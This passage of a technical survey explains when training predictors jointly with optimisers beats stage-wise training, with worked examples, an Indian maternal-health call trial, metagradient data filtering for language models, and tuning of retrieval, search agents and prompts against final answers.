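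A separately trained predictor can do equally well if it reports the whole distribution, a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 100. The optimiser can then calculate the average cost, 450 − 4w, and order 100 units, for the same average cost of 50. The gap of 200 between the two pipelines therefore comes from reducing the distribution to its mean, and either joint training or reporting the whole distribution closes it. The distribution also remains valid if the costs change. If a missing unit cost only 0.5, the best order would be 0, at an average cost of 25. An optimiser given the distribution would switch immediately, while the jointly trained predictor would keep forecasting 100, at an average cost of 50, until someone retrained it.

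For this kind of problem, a single well-chosen number is also enough. Liu gives the standard result that the shop should order enough to cover demand with a certain probability, here 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. A predictor trained separately to estimate the 90th percentile of demand would do as well as joint training, though somebody has to derive the 90% from the costs first.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, automate this step for problems with no such formula. For each training example, they try predictions close to the true values, record how good the resulting decisions are, and fit a simple loss to the results. The fitted loss can penalise errors in one quantity more than in another, or underprediction more than overprediction. They then train the predictor on this loss without running the optimiser. This produced better decisions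 than stage-wise training on three resource-allocation problems, and on two of them it also beat hand-designed methods for passing gradients through the optimiser.

### When averages are enough

Passing only the mean to the optimiser is sometimes enough. The expected travel time of a route is the sum of the expected travel times of its roads, so an optimiser that only adds up travel times needs only their averages. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the optimiser multiplies predictions together. The paper assumes that the separately trained and jointly trained predictors are both as good as their training objectives allow, with no shortage of data, so any gap between them comes from the objectives.

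Suppose a company has to choose between a city depot and a motorway depot. On dry days customers order 10 parcels, and the city depot takes 20 minutes to deliver each one. On wet days they order 30 parcels, and each takes 40 minutes. If half the days are wet, average demand is 20 parcels and the average time is 30 minutes, so a stage-wise pipeline that multiplies these averages estimates 600 minutes of delivery time a day. The true average is (200 + 1,200)/2 = 700. The motorway depot always takes 33 minutes per parcel, so it would average 660 minutes a day. The pipeline therefore chooses the city depot, although the motorway depot would take less time.

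Cameron and colleagues prove that stage-wise training on averages is optimal when the costs are a linear function of the predictions, or when the optimiser multiplies two predictions that are independent given the model's inputs. For every non-linear combination, there is a distribution on which the stage-wise pipeline does worse than the joint one. When the combination is a product, the ratio of the stage-wise pipeline's cost to the joint pipeline's can grow without limit as the number of predicted quantities increases. The proof uses pairs of quantities in which one is always zero, although both have positive averages. Their true product is therefore always zero, but the stage-wise pipeline multiplies the averages, predicts a positive cost, and chooses a worse option to avoid it.

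Further bounds come from the "price of correlation", which is the cost of the best plan that treats all uncertain quantities as independent, divided by the cost of the best plan overall. For one network-flow problem with d uncertain quantities, the worst-case ratio between stage-wise and joint training grows at least as fast as 2ᵈ. For a problem of covering a set of needs at the lowest cost, the lower bound is of the order of √d × log(log d)/log d, which increases much more slowly. These bounds show that some very bad cases exist, but not how often a real company would meet one.

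To see how the gap depends on correlation, Cameron and colleagues simulated choosing one of 20 depots for 20 customers. A hidden factor such as weather affected both demand and travel times for half of the depots. They ran ten random repetitions at each of 11 correlation strengths. Joint training matched the best achievable result throughout. The stage-wise pipeline did equally well at zero correlation and fell further behind as the correlation became more positive. Negative correlation also distorted its estimates, but in a direction that usually left the choice of depot unchanged.

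One method achieved the best achievable result in this simulation by estimating the average of demand times travel time directly from past data and giving that to the optimiser. Like the predictor that reports the whole distribution of demand, it was a separately trained first stage with a better-chosen output. Cameron and colleagues also suggest giving both predictors the weather as an input, but they warn that hidden sources of correlation are numerous and hard to find. They found no public data on which to test any of this, so they could only list published systems for buses, taxis and supply chains that multiply predictions with a plausible common cause.

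Cameron and colleagues prove that, in some problems, a jointly trained predictor can't lead to the best decision if it gives the optimiser only one value for each quantity. For example, an investor who wants to limit risk should often split money between two assets, but an optimiser that treats a single set of predicted returns as certain will put everything into the asset with the higher return, whatever returns are predicted. An accurate distribution from a separately trained model would serve the investor better. Stage-wise training also takes less computation, because it doesn't have to solve the optimisation problem at every training step, and Cameron and colleagues recommend it wherever it doesn't make decisions worse.

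### When the model is right and when it is wrong

The predictor in the stock example could match joint training because its distribution was correct. If the engineer had assumed that demand follows a bell curve, the result would have been different. The best-fitting bell curve for a demand of 0 or 100 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, so its 90% point is 50 + 1.28 × 50, or about 114. Ordering 114 units leaves 114 unsold half the time and 14 unsold the other half, for an average cost of 64 instead of 50. More data would not help, because the curve already fits as well as a bell curve can. Joint training would instead find a mean and standard deviation that lead to an order of 100, such as a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 50. This would reach the minimum cost, even though the curve would describe demand less accurately than the best-fitting one.

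Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, prove a theorem about this contrast. They call a family of models well-specified if it contains the true distribution and misspecified otherwise. Separate estimation picks the model in the family that makes the observed data most probable, then optimises. Joint training picks the model whose decisions would have performed best on the same data. A third method uses no model and picks the decision that would have performed best on past data.

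Joint training beats separate estimation when the model family is misspecified, though the method without a model does better still. When the family is well-specified and there is enough data, separate estimation does best, followed by joint training and then the method without a model. The result covers the whole distribution of regret as well as its average, so in this case separate estimation is no more likely than joint training to exceed any given level of regret.

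Joint training has an advantage under misspecification, when every available model is wrong, because it selects the model whose errors do the least harm to the decision. Separate estimation selects the model that fits the data best, even if another would lead to better decisions.

Separate training can also beat joint training, as it does in the shop example if demand really does follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation and an unknown mean. Separate estimation averages all n past demands and adds 1.28 standard deviations. Joint training picks the order that would have been cheapest on past data, which is roughly the level that 90% of past demands did not exceed. That level depends mainly on the few highest demands, so it varies more from sample to sample. For large n, the variance of the order is about 2.9 times as high under joint training. Near the best order, regret grows with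 the square of the error, so average regret is also about 2.9 times as high, and joint training needs nearly three times as much data to do equally well.

The general proof of Elmachtoub and colleagues is similar. Near the optimum, regret is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the model's parameters, and maximum likelihood, the standard method of separate estimation, has the smallest possible variance in large samples. In their setting, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the advantage of separate estimation is a constant factor.

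With linear costs, as in route planning, the advantage of separate training can be larger. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows that the regret of separate training can shrink significantly faster than the guarantees for methods that optimise decisions directly. The argument depends on how often two decisions nearly tie. A small prediction error changes the choice of route only if the two best routes have almost the same cost, and then the wrong route is only slightly worse. Halving the prediction error therefore halves the largest possible loss from a mistake and makes mistakes rarer. Liu attributes the slower learning of joint training to the information it discards. All predictions that lead to the same route receive the same score, so the score doesn't indicate which of them is closest to the truth.

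No practical model is exactly right, so applying the theorems requires considering how wrong the model is. A slightly wrong model causes a fixed loss that more data cannot remove, while the extra noise of joint training shrinks as data accumulate. This suggests that, for a slightly wrong model, separate training is better on a small dataset and joint training is better on a large one. The experiments do not all agree. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports a larger advantage for joint training when less data was available. The model may have been badly wrong, or the samples may have been too small for the theory, which describes large samples.

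### Small datasets and disturbed inputs

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DFF* that joint training on limited data tends to bias predictions until they lose their physical meaning. In a shortest-path problem, three joint methods predicted travel costs with a very different distribution from the true costs, while a model trained on squared error predicted costs that resembled the true ones. This is partly because multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number leaves the best route unchanged, so training on regret alone cannot determine their scale. This matters to anyone who wants to check the predictions or use them for another purpose.

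*DFF* keeps the separately trained predictor and multiplies each prediction by a correction factor, which joint training can set only between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the shop's forecast of 50 could rise to 55 at most, which would lower the average cost from 250 to 230. The predictor does not have to be differentiable, so the method also works with decision trees and simulators. Yang and colleagues report that the corrected predictions consistently led to better decisions than the uncorrected ones, including in two problems of allocating subsidies on a ride-hailing platform.

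Mandi and colleagues benchmarked eleven training methods on seven problems, using public data. They allowed uncertainty only in the costs, not the constraints, because a wrong prediction about a constraint can lead to a decision that is impossible to carry out. This excludes many practical problems, such as planning hospital staffing without knowing how many nurses will be available.

Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, used settings from that work to train ten joint methods and one stage-wise baseline, then slightly altered the trained models' inputs in the direction expected to most increase either prediction error or regret. All the methods held up fairly well when choosing investments and finding paths across game maps. In a selection problem based on Irish electricity prices, the stage-wise baseline was among the most robust at one capacity limit but not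 at the other. There, the joint methods with the lowest initial regret were the most robust to alterations aimed at prediction error and the least robust to those aimed at regret.

Farhat argues that a model is fragile if it reaches good decisions through predictions that are far from the truth. The pattern of results fits this explanation, but the comparison with stage-wise training is incomplete because Farhat did not test the stage-wise baseline against the attack on decisions. The experiments also provide little evidence about errors in the training data, which remained clean throughout. Farhat cites separate work in which attackers harmed joint methods by tampering with training data.

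### Calls to mothers in India

The strongest test outside simulation comes from ARMMAN, a non-profit in India that sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can personally call some of them to encourage them, but there are far too few workers to reach everyone.

Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe a pipeline that chooses which women health workers call each week. A woman counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A neural network uses details from her registration, such as age, education and income, to predict how likely she is to be engaged next week. It makes four predictions, one for each combination of being engaged or not this week and receiving a call or not. The optimiser turns these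 into a priority score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest reward for not calling a woman that would make calling and not calling her equally attractive. Health workers call the women with the highest scores.

The researchers trained the stage-wise network to match past listening records. They trained the joint network to maximise an estimate of total listening, calculated from records of past calls made under a different policy, and passed the gradient back through the Whittle index. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* had earlier compared the two approaches in simulations, including one based on ARMMAN's data. The stage-wise network had the smaller prediction error, but the joint network led to better decisions.

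The field trial randomly assigned 9,000 women to three groups of 3,000. One group received no live calls. In the other two, health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks, following the stage-wise pipeline in one group and the joint pipeline in the other. *Case Study*, the first account of the trial, notes that previous work had shown the method only in simulation. The researchers counted one engagement drop for each week in which a woman who was engaged at the start was no longer engaged, then subtracted any gains among women who were not engaged at the start. The group without calls had 1,765 drops in total. The joint pipeline prevented 560 of them, or about 31%, and the stage-wise pipeline prevented 181, or 10%. With 1,800 calls in each group, joint training prevented about one drop for every three calls, and stage-wise training about one for every ten.

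Verma, Mate and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health*, attribute the difference to a better boundary between women to call and women not to call, and to more useful predictions for the women who contribute most to the result. This agrees with the theory, because the model is almost certainly misspecified. It has only two states and relies on a handful of registration details, which can hardly capture why someone stops listening to phone messages.

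The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. *Decisions and Deployment* gives no significance test for the difference between the two pipelines. It also describes an earlier seven-week trial with 23,003 women, in which a stage-wise pipeline reduced drops by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044). In the later trial, a stage-wise pipeline achieved 10%. This difference between trials is as large as the difference between the two methods in the later trial, though some of it may be due to the trials' different lengths and participants.

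Listening is only a stand-in for health. A later study of 34,453 women compared calls chosen by the joint pipeline with no calls. Interviewers who did not know each woman's group asked about her health after the birth. Women who had received calls scored higher on still taking calcium pills (0.306 against 0.244, p = 0.041) and on knowing their baby's birth weight (0.836 against 0.766, p = 0.008). The difference for iron pills was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.098). These questions came from a wider survey, which makes a chance result more likely. The study supports the calls, but it had no stage-wise group, so it cannot show whether joint training improved anyone's health.

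## What is gained by choosing training data against the final metric?

Builders of language models usually tune their data filters separately from the rest of the pipeline. Calian and colleagues (2025) described the normal practice as removing bad text with hand-written rules and then deciding by hand how much to take from each source. A common rule keeps pages that resemble text considered high-quality, such as encyclopaedia articles. Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry found in *DsDm* (2024) that selecting text this way could do no better than selecting at random, and could even do worse. They instead fitted datamodels and picked the examples that these regressions predicted would help most on chosen tasks.

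A well-written page may contain little that the model hasn't already learned, and a badly written one may contain exactly the knowledge a test requires. Researchers have built several filters that learn from a held-out score rather than from resemblance to reference text. Their reported accuracy gains over random selection range from about one to fifteen points, and the largest come from selecting data for a narrow subject.

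### DataRater, step by step

In DataRater, the network that weights the training texts, or rater, has 50 million parameters. Calian and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Eight language models, each with 400 million parameters, start from random weights. Each draws a batch of 128 texts from the corpus.
2. The rater scores the texts, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. In a batch of three with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
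3. Each language model takes two training steps on batches weighted in this way.
4. Each model then tries to predict 128 held-out texts. The metagradient carries the resulting loss back through the two steps to the rater's parameters.
5. The procedure averages the eight resulting updates, changes the rater and starts again. After 8,000 rounds the rater is finished.

From time to time the language models restart from scratch, so that the rater meets models at every stage of learning.

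To discard 75% of the text and fill a training batch of 128, the trained rater scores 512 texts and keeps the 128 with the highest scores. It can also filter texts one at a time by converting each score into a percentile, so many machines can filter a large corpus in parallel.

The outer loss in these experiments was the error in predicting held-out text from the same corpus. The rater's training used no tests of knowledge or reasoning. The rater learned which texts help a model learn to predict the rest of the corpus sooner, whatever the quality of that corpus.

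Calian and colleagues tried this on three collections of text. The Pile is a large mixture with little filtering, C4 is a web crawl cleaned with strict rules, and C4/noclean is the same crawl with less cleaning. To decide how much to discard, they tried five proportions with a 50-million-parameter model, and the best proportion was the same for larger models. The table gives results for language models with a billion parameters. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the last column averages the paper's five accuracy tests, including HellaSwag.

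| Corpus | Share discarded | Held-out loss, unfiltered and filtered | HellaSwag, unfiltered and filtered | Average of five tests, unfiltered and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75% | 2.08, 2.03 | 41.5%, 46.2% | 45.6%, 47.7% |
| C4/noclean | 50% | 1.64, 1.59 | 35.0%, 36.9% | 41.9%, 42.4% |
| C4 | 10% | 2.64, 2.63 | 50.3%, 50.8% | 48.1%, 48.9% |

On the two dirtier collections, the filtered models also reached the unfiltered models' final performance with less computation. The largest reduction was 46.6%, after accounting for the computation used to score the text. On C4 the gains were small, and on some measures the filtered model never matched the unfiltered one. For example, its loss on Wikipedia text was 2.97, compared with 2.95 for the unfiltered model.

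The 46.6% saving excludes the computation used to train the rater, which was about 58.4% of that used for one billion-parameter run. A team that trained a single such model would therefore use about 112% of the normal computation, even at the best rate of saving. The cumulative saving would exceed the rater's training computation during the second run. That computation would be negligible compared with the training of a much larger model, provided that the ratings still worked at that size.

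In the same table, a model trained on ordinary C4, without a rater, averaged 48.1%, while the model trained on the rater's selection from C4/noclean averaged 42.4%. C4's makers had used simple rules, such as identifying the language, dropping lines without final punctuation and removing repeated passages. On these five tests, those rules helped far more than the rater did. But the rater was trained to improve predictions of C4/noclean, including its junk, so the comparison is better evidence about the choice of outer loss than about metagradients. It also limits what can be concluded from *DsDm*, because hand-written cleaning clearly can help even though selecting for resemblance to good sources may not.

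The rater learned to reject much of what a human editor would, including garbled character encodings, errors from scanned pages, long stretches of blank space and private security keys. It also gave low ratings to text in languages other than English. More than 97% of the Pile is English, so other languages contributed little to the held-out loss. Calian and colleagues warn that the same mechanism could give low ratings to text about any group underrepresented in the held-out data.

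### Aiming at particular tasks

Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to optimise a target much closer to the final test. They entered the smallest of the four sizes of DataComp, a data-selection competition. The organisers fix the training procedure and supply a large pool of captioned images from the internet, and entrants choose only which examples to train on. The score is the average over 38 benchmarks. The researchers' target was a set of examples from the same tasks as the benchmarks but outside the official test set, such as the training images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

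Within a few outer steps, the metagradient selection passed the previous leader, EcoDatum. Its final lead over EcoDatum was about as large as EcoDatum's lead over training with no selection. The metagradient may not account for all of this gain. *TADS* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) places EcoDatum among the methods that estimate general quality without regard to any task, so the two entries differed in the information they used about the benchmark as well as in their algorithm.

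A second experiment comes closer to isolating the algorithm's effect, because the rival method, LESS, also had access to examples of each task. LESS selects training examples whose gradients resemble those of the target examples. The pool held 270,679 instructions with answers, and the model was Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. BBH is a set of 23 reasoning tasks, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects.

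| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Selected by metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The lead over LESS is 1.5 points on reasoning and under one point on knowledge. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that instruction data may affect a model's reasoning more than its knowledge. They also saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising when an optimiser adjusts 270,679 counts to fit a few target examples.

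Training data that suits one task can harm performance on another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of images full of writing, which help a model read text in pictures but may make it worse at classifying objects. Their method gives each captioned image a value based on its general quality, its similarity to each of several tasks and the rarity of its subject. They then train a small proxy model on candidate selections and use its combined scores on all the tasks to adjust how the method weighs these three factors. They report that training on 36% of the CC12M collection gave better results than training on the full set on all eight benchmarks, and that their method improved on other selection methods by an average of 1.0%.

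### Filters that follow the model

A text that helps a model early in training may be useless once the model has learned what it contains. DataRater gives a text the same rating throughout training, whereas *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updates its ratings between rounds of training. *BLISS* also avoids using any pre-trained model to judge the data. Hao, Yu and colleagues object that if GPT-3.5 rates the pages, as in the earlier method QuRating, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from selection and how much from GPT-3.5. The terms of many commercial models also forbid using them to help train other models.

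The main language model first trains on random text for 10,000 steps. It then stays fixed while two small models learn from a sample of the corpus. The scorer gives each text a weight, and the proxy trains on the weighted texts with a penalty for departing from the main model's predictions. The scorer is trained to reduce the proxy's loss on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. Hao and colleagues compute the metagradient with the implicit formula, replacing the inverse Hessian with three steps of gradient descent on an equivalent problem. The scorer then rates a fresh fifth of C4, and the main model trains on the top 20% for another 10,000 steps. The cycle repeats until the main model has had five rounds.

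MATES, an earlier method, estimates an example's value from the effect of a single training step. A billion-parameter model averaged 46.4% across nine tests when trained on randomly chosen text, 47.5% with text chosen by MATES and 47.9% with text chosen by the new method. For a 410-million-parameter model, the averages were 44.5%, 45.7% and 45.9%, respectively.

If the nine tests are independent, each of these averages has a standard error of about 0.45 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.64. By this measure, the billion-parameter model's lead of 1.5 points over random text is probably real, but its lead of 0.4 over MATES could easily be chance. The paper prints a larger standard error beside each average, 1.3 or 1.4 points, which would make all the differences look like noise. That figure matches the mean of the nine tests' separate errors, but errors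 partly cancel in an average. Neither calculation includes variation between training runs. Hao and colleagues also express the lead over MATES as reaching the same score 1.7 times as fast, but scores rise slowly late in training, so a small difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in steps.

In two of their ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to measure its contribution, average accuracy fell by 0.5 points when they replaced bilevel optimisation with a single-level version that updated the scorer and the proxy together, and by 1.4 points when they removed the penalty that keeps the proxy close to the main model. Keeping the proxy similar to the main model apparently mattered more than the bilevel structure.

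*BLADE* (2026) selects single tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model predicts, and revises its choices during training. It turns the bilevel problem into a single one with a penalty:

minimise ℒ_val(w) + λ[ℒ_train(α, w) − min over u of ℒ_train(α, u)]

Here α holds one weight per token, ℒ_val is the loss on target examples and ℒ_train is the weighted loss on the training text. The model u trains only on the selected text, while the reference model w also learns from the target examples. The bracket measures how much worse w fits the selected text than the best possible model does. Raising the weight of token n changes the objective in proportion to

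ℓₙ(w) − ℓₙ(u)

which is the token's loss under w minus its loss under u. The most useful tokens are those that the reference model predicts much better. Suppose one token has a loss of 3.0 under u and 2.2 under w, and another has 6.0 and 5.9. The first has a difference of −0.8 and is worth learning. The second is harder, but knowing the target hardly helps to predict it, so it may be noise. The method keeps the best 60% of tokens in each batch. The model still reads the others as context but does not learn to predict them.

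An earlier method, RHO-1, uses a similar difference but trains its reference model in advance and never updates it. Once the main model catches up with that reference, the differences shrink towards zero or turn positive and no longer show which tokens matter. *BLADE* resets the reference model to a copy of the main model every 1,000 steps, then trains it for 300 steps on data that includes the target examples, so it stays slightly ahead of the main model.

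The experiments continued training two models on mathematical web pages, using collections of maths problems as the target. Across nine tests, a model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 29.7%, compared with 25.7% using RHO-1 and 14.7% using random tokens. Llama-2, with seven billion parameters, averaged 43.8%, compared with 41.1% and 32.3%. With a broader target and a broader pool of text, the smaller model's lead over random tokens was only 2.1 points, 51.7% against 49.6%. The starting models already handled general text fairly well, and random web text contains much of what helps on a general test. Most tokens on a mathematical web page, by contrast, probably do little to help a model solve problems.

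The paper proves that the procedure converges towards a point where no small change to the weights would help. Convergence is slow, as halving the remaining gap takes about 16 times as many steps. The proof also requires a penalty λ that grows with the length of training. The experiments used λ = 1, so the theorem does not cover them and the evidence for that setting is empirical.

### Tuning the proportions of a mixture

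A coarser approach adjusts how much data comes from each source instead of selecting individual texts, as in the search by Chen and colleagues over mixtures of encyclopaedias, news and medicine. A mixture of ten sources has only nine free proportions, so it can be searched using scores alone, and the small number of proportions limits overfitting. The disadvantage is that this approach treats every text from a source as equally useful.

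For DataRater, Calian and colleagues tried weighting single tokens, whole texts and whole sources, and got the best results from whole texts. This is consistent with the success of *BLADE* with tokens, because *BLADE* targeted a specialised subject and DataRater targeted the corpus itself. Filtering texts also changes the mixture of sources without anyone setting it. The proportions of sources in the Pile shifted as DataRater discarded more of it.

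In another experiment by Calian and colleagues, the weight the rater gave to each source could depend on the language model's current state, and it changed as training went on. A team that fixes its data proportions at the start gives up any benefit from such changes.

### Comparing with random choice at equal cost

A fair comparison gives random selection the same computation as the method it is tested against, including the computation used to choose the data. Most of these studies instead matched the amount of training text.

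| Experiment | Random choice | Selected data | Extra cost of selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, 410 million parameters | 44.5% | 45.9% | 27% more computation |
| Hao and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 46.4% | 47.9% | 11% more computation |
| *BLADE*, maths, 1.1 billion parameters | 14.7% | 29.7% | 162% more time |
| *BLADE*, maths, 7 billion parameters | 32.3% | 43.8% | 135% more time |

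In both of Hao and colleagues' experiments, learning the ratings took less than 2% of the total computation. Nearly all the extra computation came from applying the scorer to the whole corpus. That amount depends on the sizes of the corpus and the scorer, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the main model grows. A random baseline with 11% more training might have closed part of the 1.5-point gap, but they did not run one.

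The effect of a larger budget is easier to estimate for the maths experiments, because *BLADE* includes models trained on all five billion tokens of the pool instead of a random three billion. These models scored 16.7% and 33.8%, only 2.0 and 1.5 points above the random baselines. They still took less time to train than the selective method, but at that rate of improvement, additional random text would not have brought them close to the selective method's scores.

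Those experiments lack a control that trains the main model directly on the maths problems used to train the reference model. The random baseline never saw these problems, but what the reference model learned from them reached the main model through the choice of tokens. Direct training might have brought much of the gain for less work. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the fifteen-point gain came from having good target examples and how much came from the selection method.

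Some of the benefit of selection may not require a final metric. *Data Agent* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as end-to-end, but the reward combines the model's current training loss on an example with the model's uncertainty about the answer, and uses no held-out data. The paper reports cutting the compute needed to train on ImageNet by more than half without losing accuracy. On MMLU, a seven-billion-parameter model that trained on half of the data did 2% better than one that trained on all of it. Skipping examples that a model has already mastered saves time whatever the final test is. Researchers would need to compare a filter like this with a metagradient filter, on the same data and budget, to find out what the final metric contributes.

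### Do choices made with small models hold for large ones?

Computing metagradients through a very large model is impractical, so the method is useful to leading developers only if a small model can choose data for a large one. Calian and colleagues trained a rater using models with 400 million parameters, then used the data it selected to train models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The selected data improved 73 of 84 results across the model sizes, corpora and measures.

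How the benefit changes with model size depends on the measure. On the Pile, the reduction in held-out loss shrank from 0.23 for the smallest model to 0.05 for the largest, while the gain on HellaSwag grew from 0.5 to 4.7 points. The smallest models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on HellaSwag, so better data had little room to show an effect. Neither trend can safely be extended to models hundreds of times larger.

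Raters that learned from models with 400 million parameters gave better and more consistent results than raters that learned from models with 150 million. Calian and colleagues found that model size made more difference than the number of models or the number of steps in the metagradient.

Hao and colleagues reused the text chosen for their billion-parameter model to train one with 2.8 billion parameters. After three rounds it scored 49.0%, against 47.6% for a model trained on text chosen by MATES. Both models trained on random text in the first round, after which the MATES model was ahead by 0.7 points. That gap gives a rough idea of the noise between runs, and the final lead is only twice as large. No model trained on random text for all three rounds, so the experiment does not measure how much either method improved on random selection.

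*BLADE* provides the most informative test because it also ran the selection at full size. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 averaged 43.8% on the maths tests when it selected its own tokens, 37.2% when the 1.1-billion-parameter model selected them, and 32.3% with random tokens. The small model's choices therefore kept about 43% of the gain on average. However, one of the nine tests, the SAT, has only 32 questions, and there the small model's selection happened to score 40.6% against 21.9%. Without that test, the share falls to about 27%.

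The paper's explanation is that a small model may treat a token as noise when it is merely too hard for that model, and a larger model could learn from it. Timing may also matter, because the method picks tokens to suit what the model has learned so far, and a larger model learns at a different pace. DataRater's selections may transfer better across model sizes because they mostly remove text that is bad for a model of any size, such as garbled encodings. It is less clear whether they would still help with a corpus that engineers had already cleaned well, since the gains on C4 were small even at a billion parameters.

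Little is publicly known about the use of these methods in frontier models. Calian and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and thank the Gemini data team for discussions, but they do not report using the rater to train a Gemini model. The largest model through which they computed metagradients had 27 billion parameters, and it was being fine-tuned on instructions with only a restricted set of parameters updated. When the target was conversations chosen by people, the rater strongly favoured forums, question-and-answer sites and podcasts, but the paper gives no test scores for the resulting models. Calian and colleagues call it an open question whether the method can scale to extremely large models when training updates every parameter.

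## How are retrieval, prompts and agent workflows tuned against the final answer?

A trained language model often works inside a larger system that calls it several times and connects the calls with searches or other programs. Suppose one call turns a user's question into a search query, a search engine returns documents, a second call summarises them and a third writes the answer. Backpropagation can't carry an error in the answer back to the query, because the text passed between calls is discrete and the search engine has no gradient. Engineers often don't have the model's weights either, because its owner sells access but keeps them private.

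Engineers can restore part of the gradient for a neural retriever, but they have to tune most other stages using the final score or a written account of what went wrong.

### Training the retriever with the reader

Retrieval-augmented generation takes its name from a paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Its retriever has two networks. The query encoder turns a question x into a list of numbers q(x), and the document encoder turns a passage z into a list d(z). Passages whose numbers match the question's get a higher probability:

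p(z | x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

The system keeps the best five or ten passages. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the reader works out how likely the answer y would be given each passage, and the system takes a weighted average:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The cut-off after the top few passages still blocks gradients, but the weights of the passages kept vary smoothly with their matching scores. Suppose two passages have a weight of 0.5 each, and the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The weighted average is 0.5, of which the first passage contributes 0.4, or 80%. The slope of log p(y | x) with respect to a passage's matching score is the passage's share of that average minus its current weight, which is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for the first passage and −0.3 for the second. Training therefore adjusts the query encoder to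 favour the first passage, even though nobody labelled it as correct. Training makes no such correction for a useful passage outside the top ten.

Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder and the reader this way but left the document encoder unchanged. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages and stored a list of numbers for each. Every change to the document encoder would have made all 21 million lists out of date. An earlier system, REALM, periodically recomputed its lists during training, which took a lot of computation. Lewis and colleagues got strong results without doing so.

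Joint training made a modest contribution. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the system scored 31.8% with a fixed keyword search, 41.2% with a neural retriever trained separately, and 44.0% when the query encoder also learned from the answers. More than three-quarters of the gain over keyword search came with the separately trained retriever, which had learned from labelled passages, including passages for Natural Questions. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, keyword search did slightly better than the jointly trained retriever (75.1% against 74.5%). The paper suggests that this may be because FEVER claims mostly concern named people and things, which are easy to find by matching words.

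### Learning when and what to search

That system searches once, using the user's question. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write its own queries. The model reasons in text and can write a query between two special markers. The system then runs the search, adds the top three passages to the text and lets the model continue, so it can search again or answer. The reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. Training uses a policy gradient to make the words of successful runs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

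Much of the text in each run comes from the search engine. Training on those passages as if the model had written them would also change how likely the model was to produce them, which has nothing to do with searching well. Jin and colleagues therefore left the retrieved text out of the training loss. Across seven question sets, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% when that text was excluded and 34.3% when it was included.

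The same model family averaged 30.4% with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. That baseline had no training on the task and searched only once, so either difference could have contributed to the gap. A model prompted to search repeatedly, without training, averaged 23.9%, and one trained by reinforcement learning without search averaged 27.6%, so neither method was enough alone. The training questions came from two of the seven sets, and the trained model also beat all the baselines on the other five. A three-billion-parameter model gained less, reaching 33.6% at best against 27.0% for ordinary retrieval.

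The results also depended on the learning algorithm. PPO, the default, trains a second network to predict the reward. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps. The model that had reached 43.1% under PPO reached only 35.0% under GRPO. With a version already tuned to follow instructions, GRPO scored slightly higher than PPO, 39.6% to 38.5%.

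*ReSearch* (2025) applied the same idea at about the same time, using GRPO without worked examples of reasoning. Two months later, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied the design choices in depth. *Search-R1* kept the retriever fixed, as the document encoder had been in 2020, so training against the final answer changed the queries but not how the search engine ranked documents.

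### Rewriting prompts from records of failure

Prompts can be changed without access to the model's weights, which reinforcement learning needs. The first prompt optimisers relied mainly on scores. DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls, runs a program on training questions and puts examples from successful runs into the program's prompts. MIPROv2, an optimiser available in DSPy, also drafts alternative instructions for each call and uses Bayesian optimisation to find a good combination. TextGrad uses a language model to write criticism and passes it back to earlier stages, in imitation of backpropagation.

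Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start from the observation that a failed run leaves behind far more information than a score. Their optimiser works as follows:

1. It scores the starting system on every question in a validation set.
2. It picks one existing version of the system and one prompt within it, taking the prompts in turn.
3. It runs that version on three training questions and records what went into and came out of the chosen call, including the model's reasoning.
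4. The scorer returns a number and, where possible, an explanation, such as a compiler's error message.
5. A language model reads the current prompt, the records and the explanations, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
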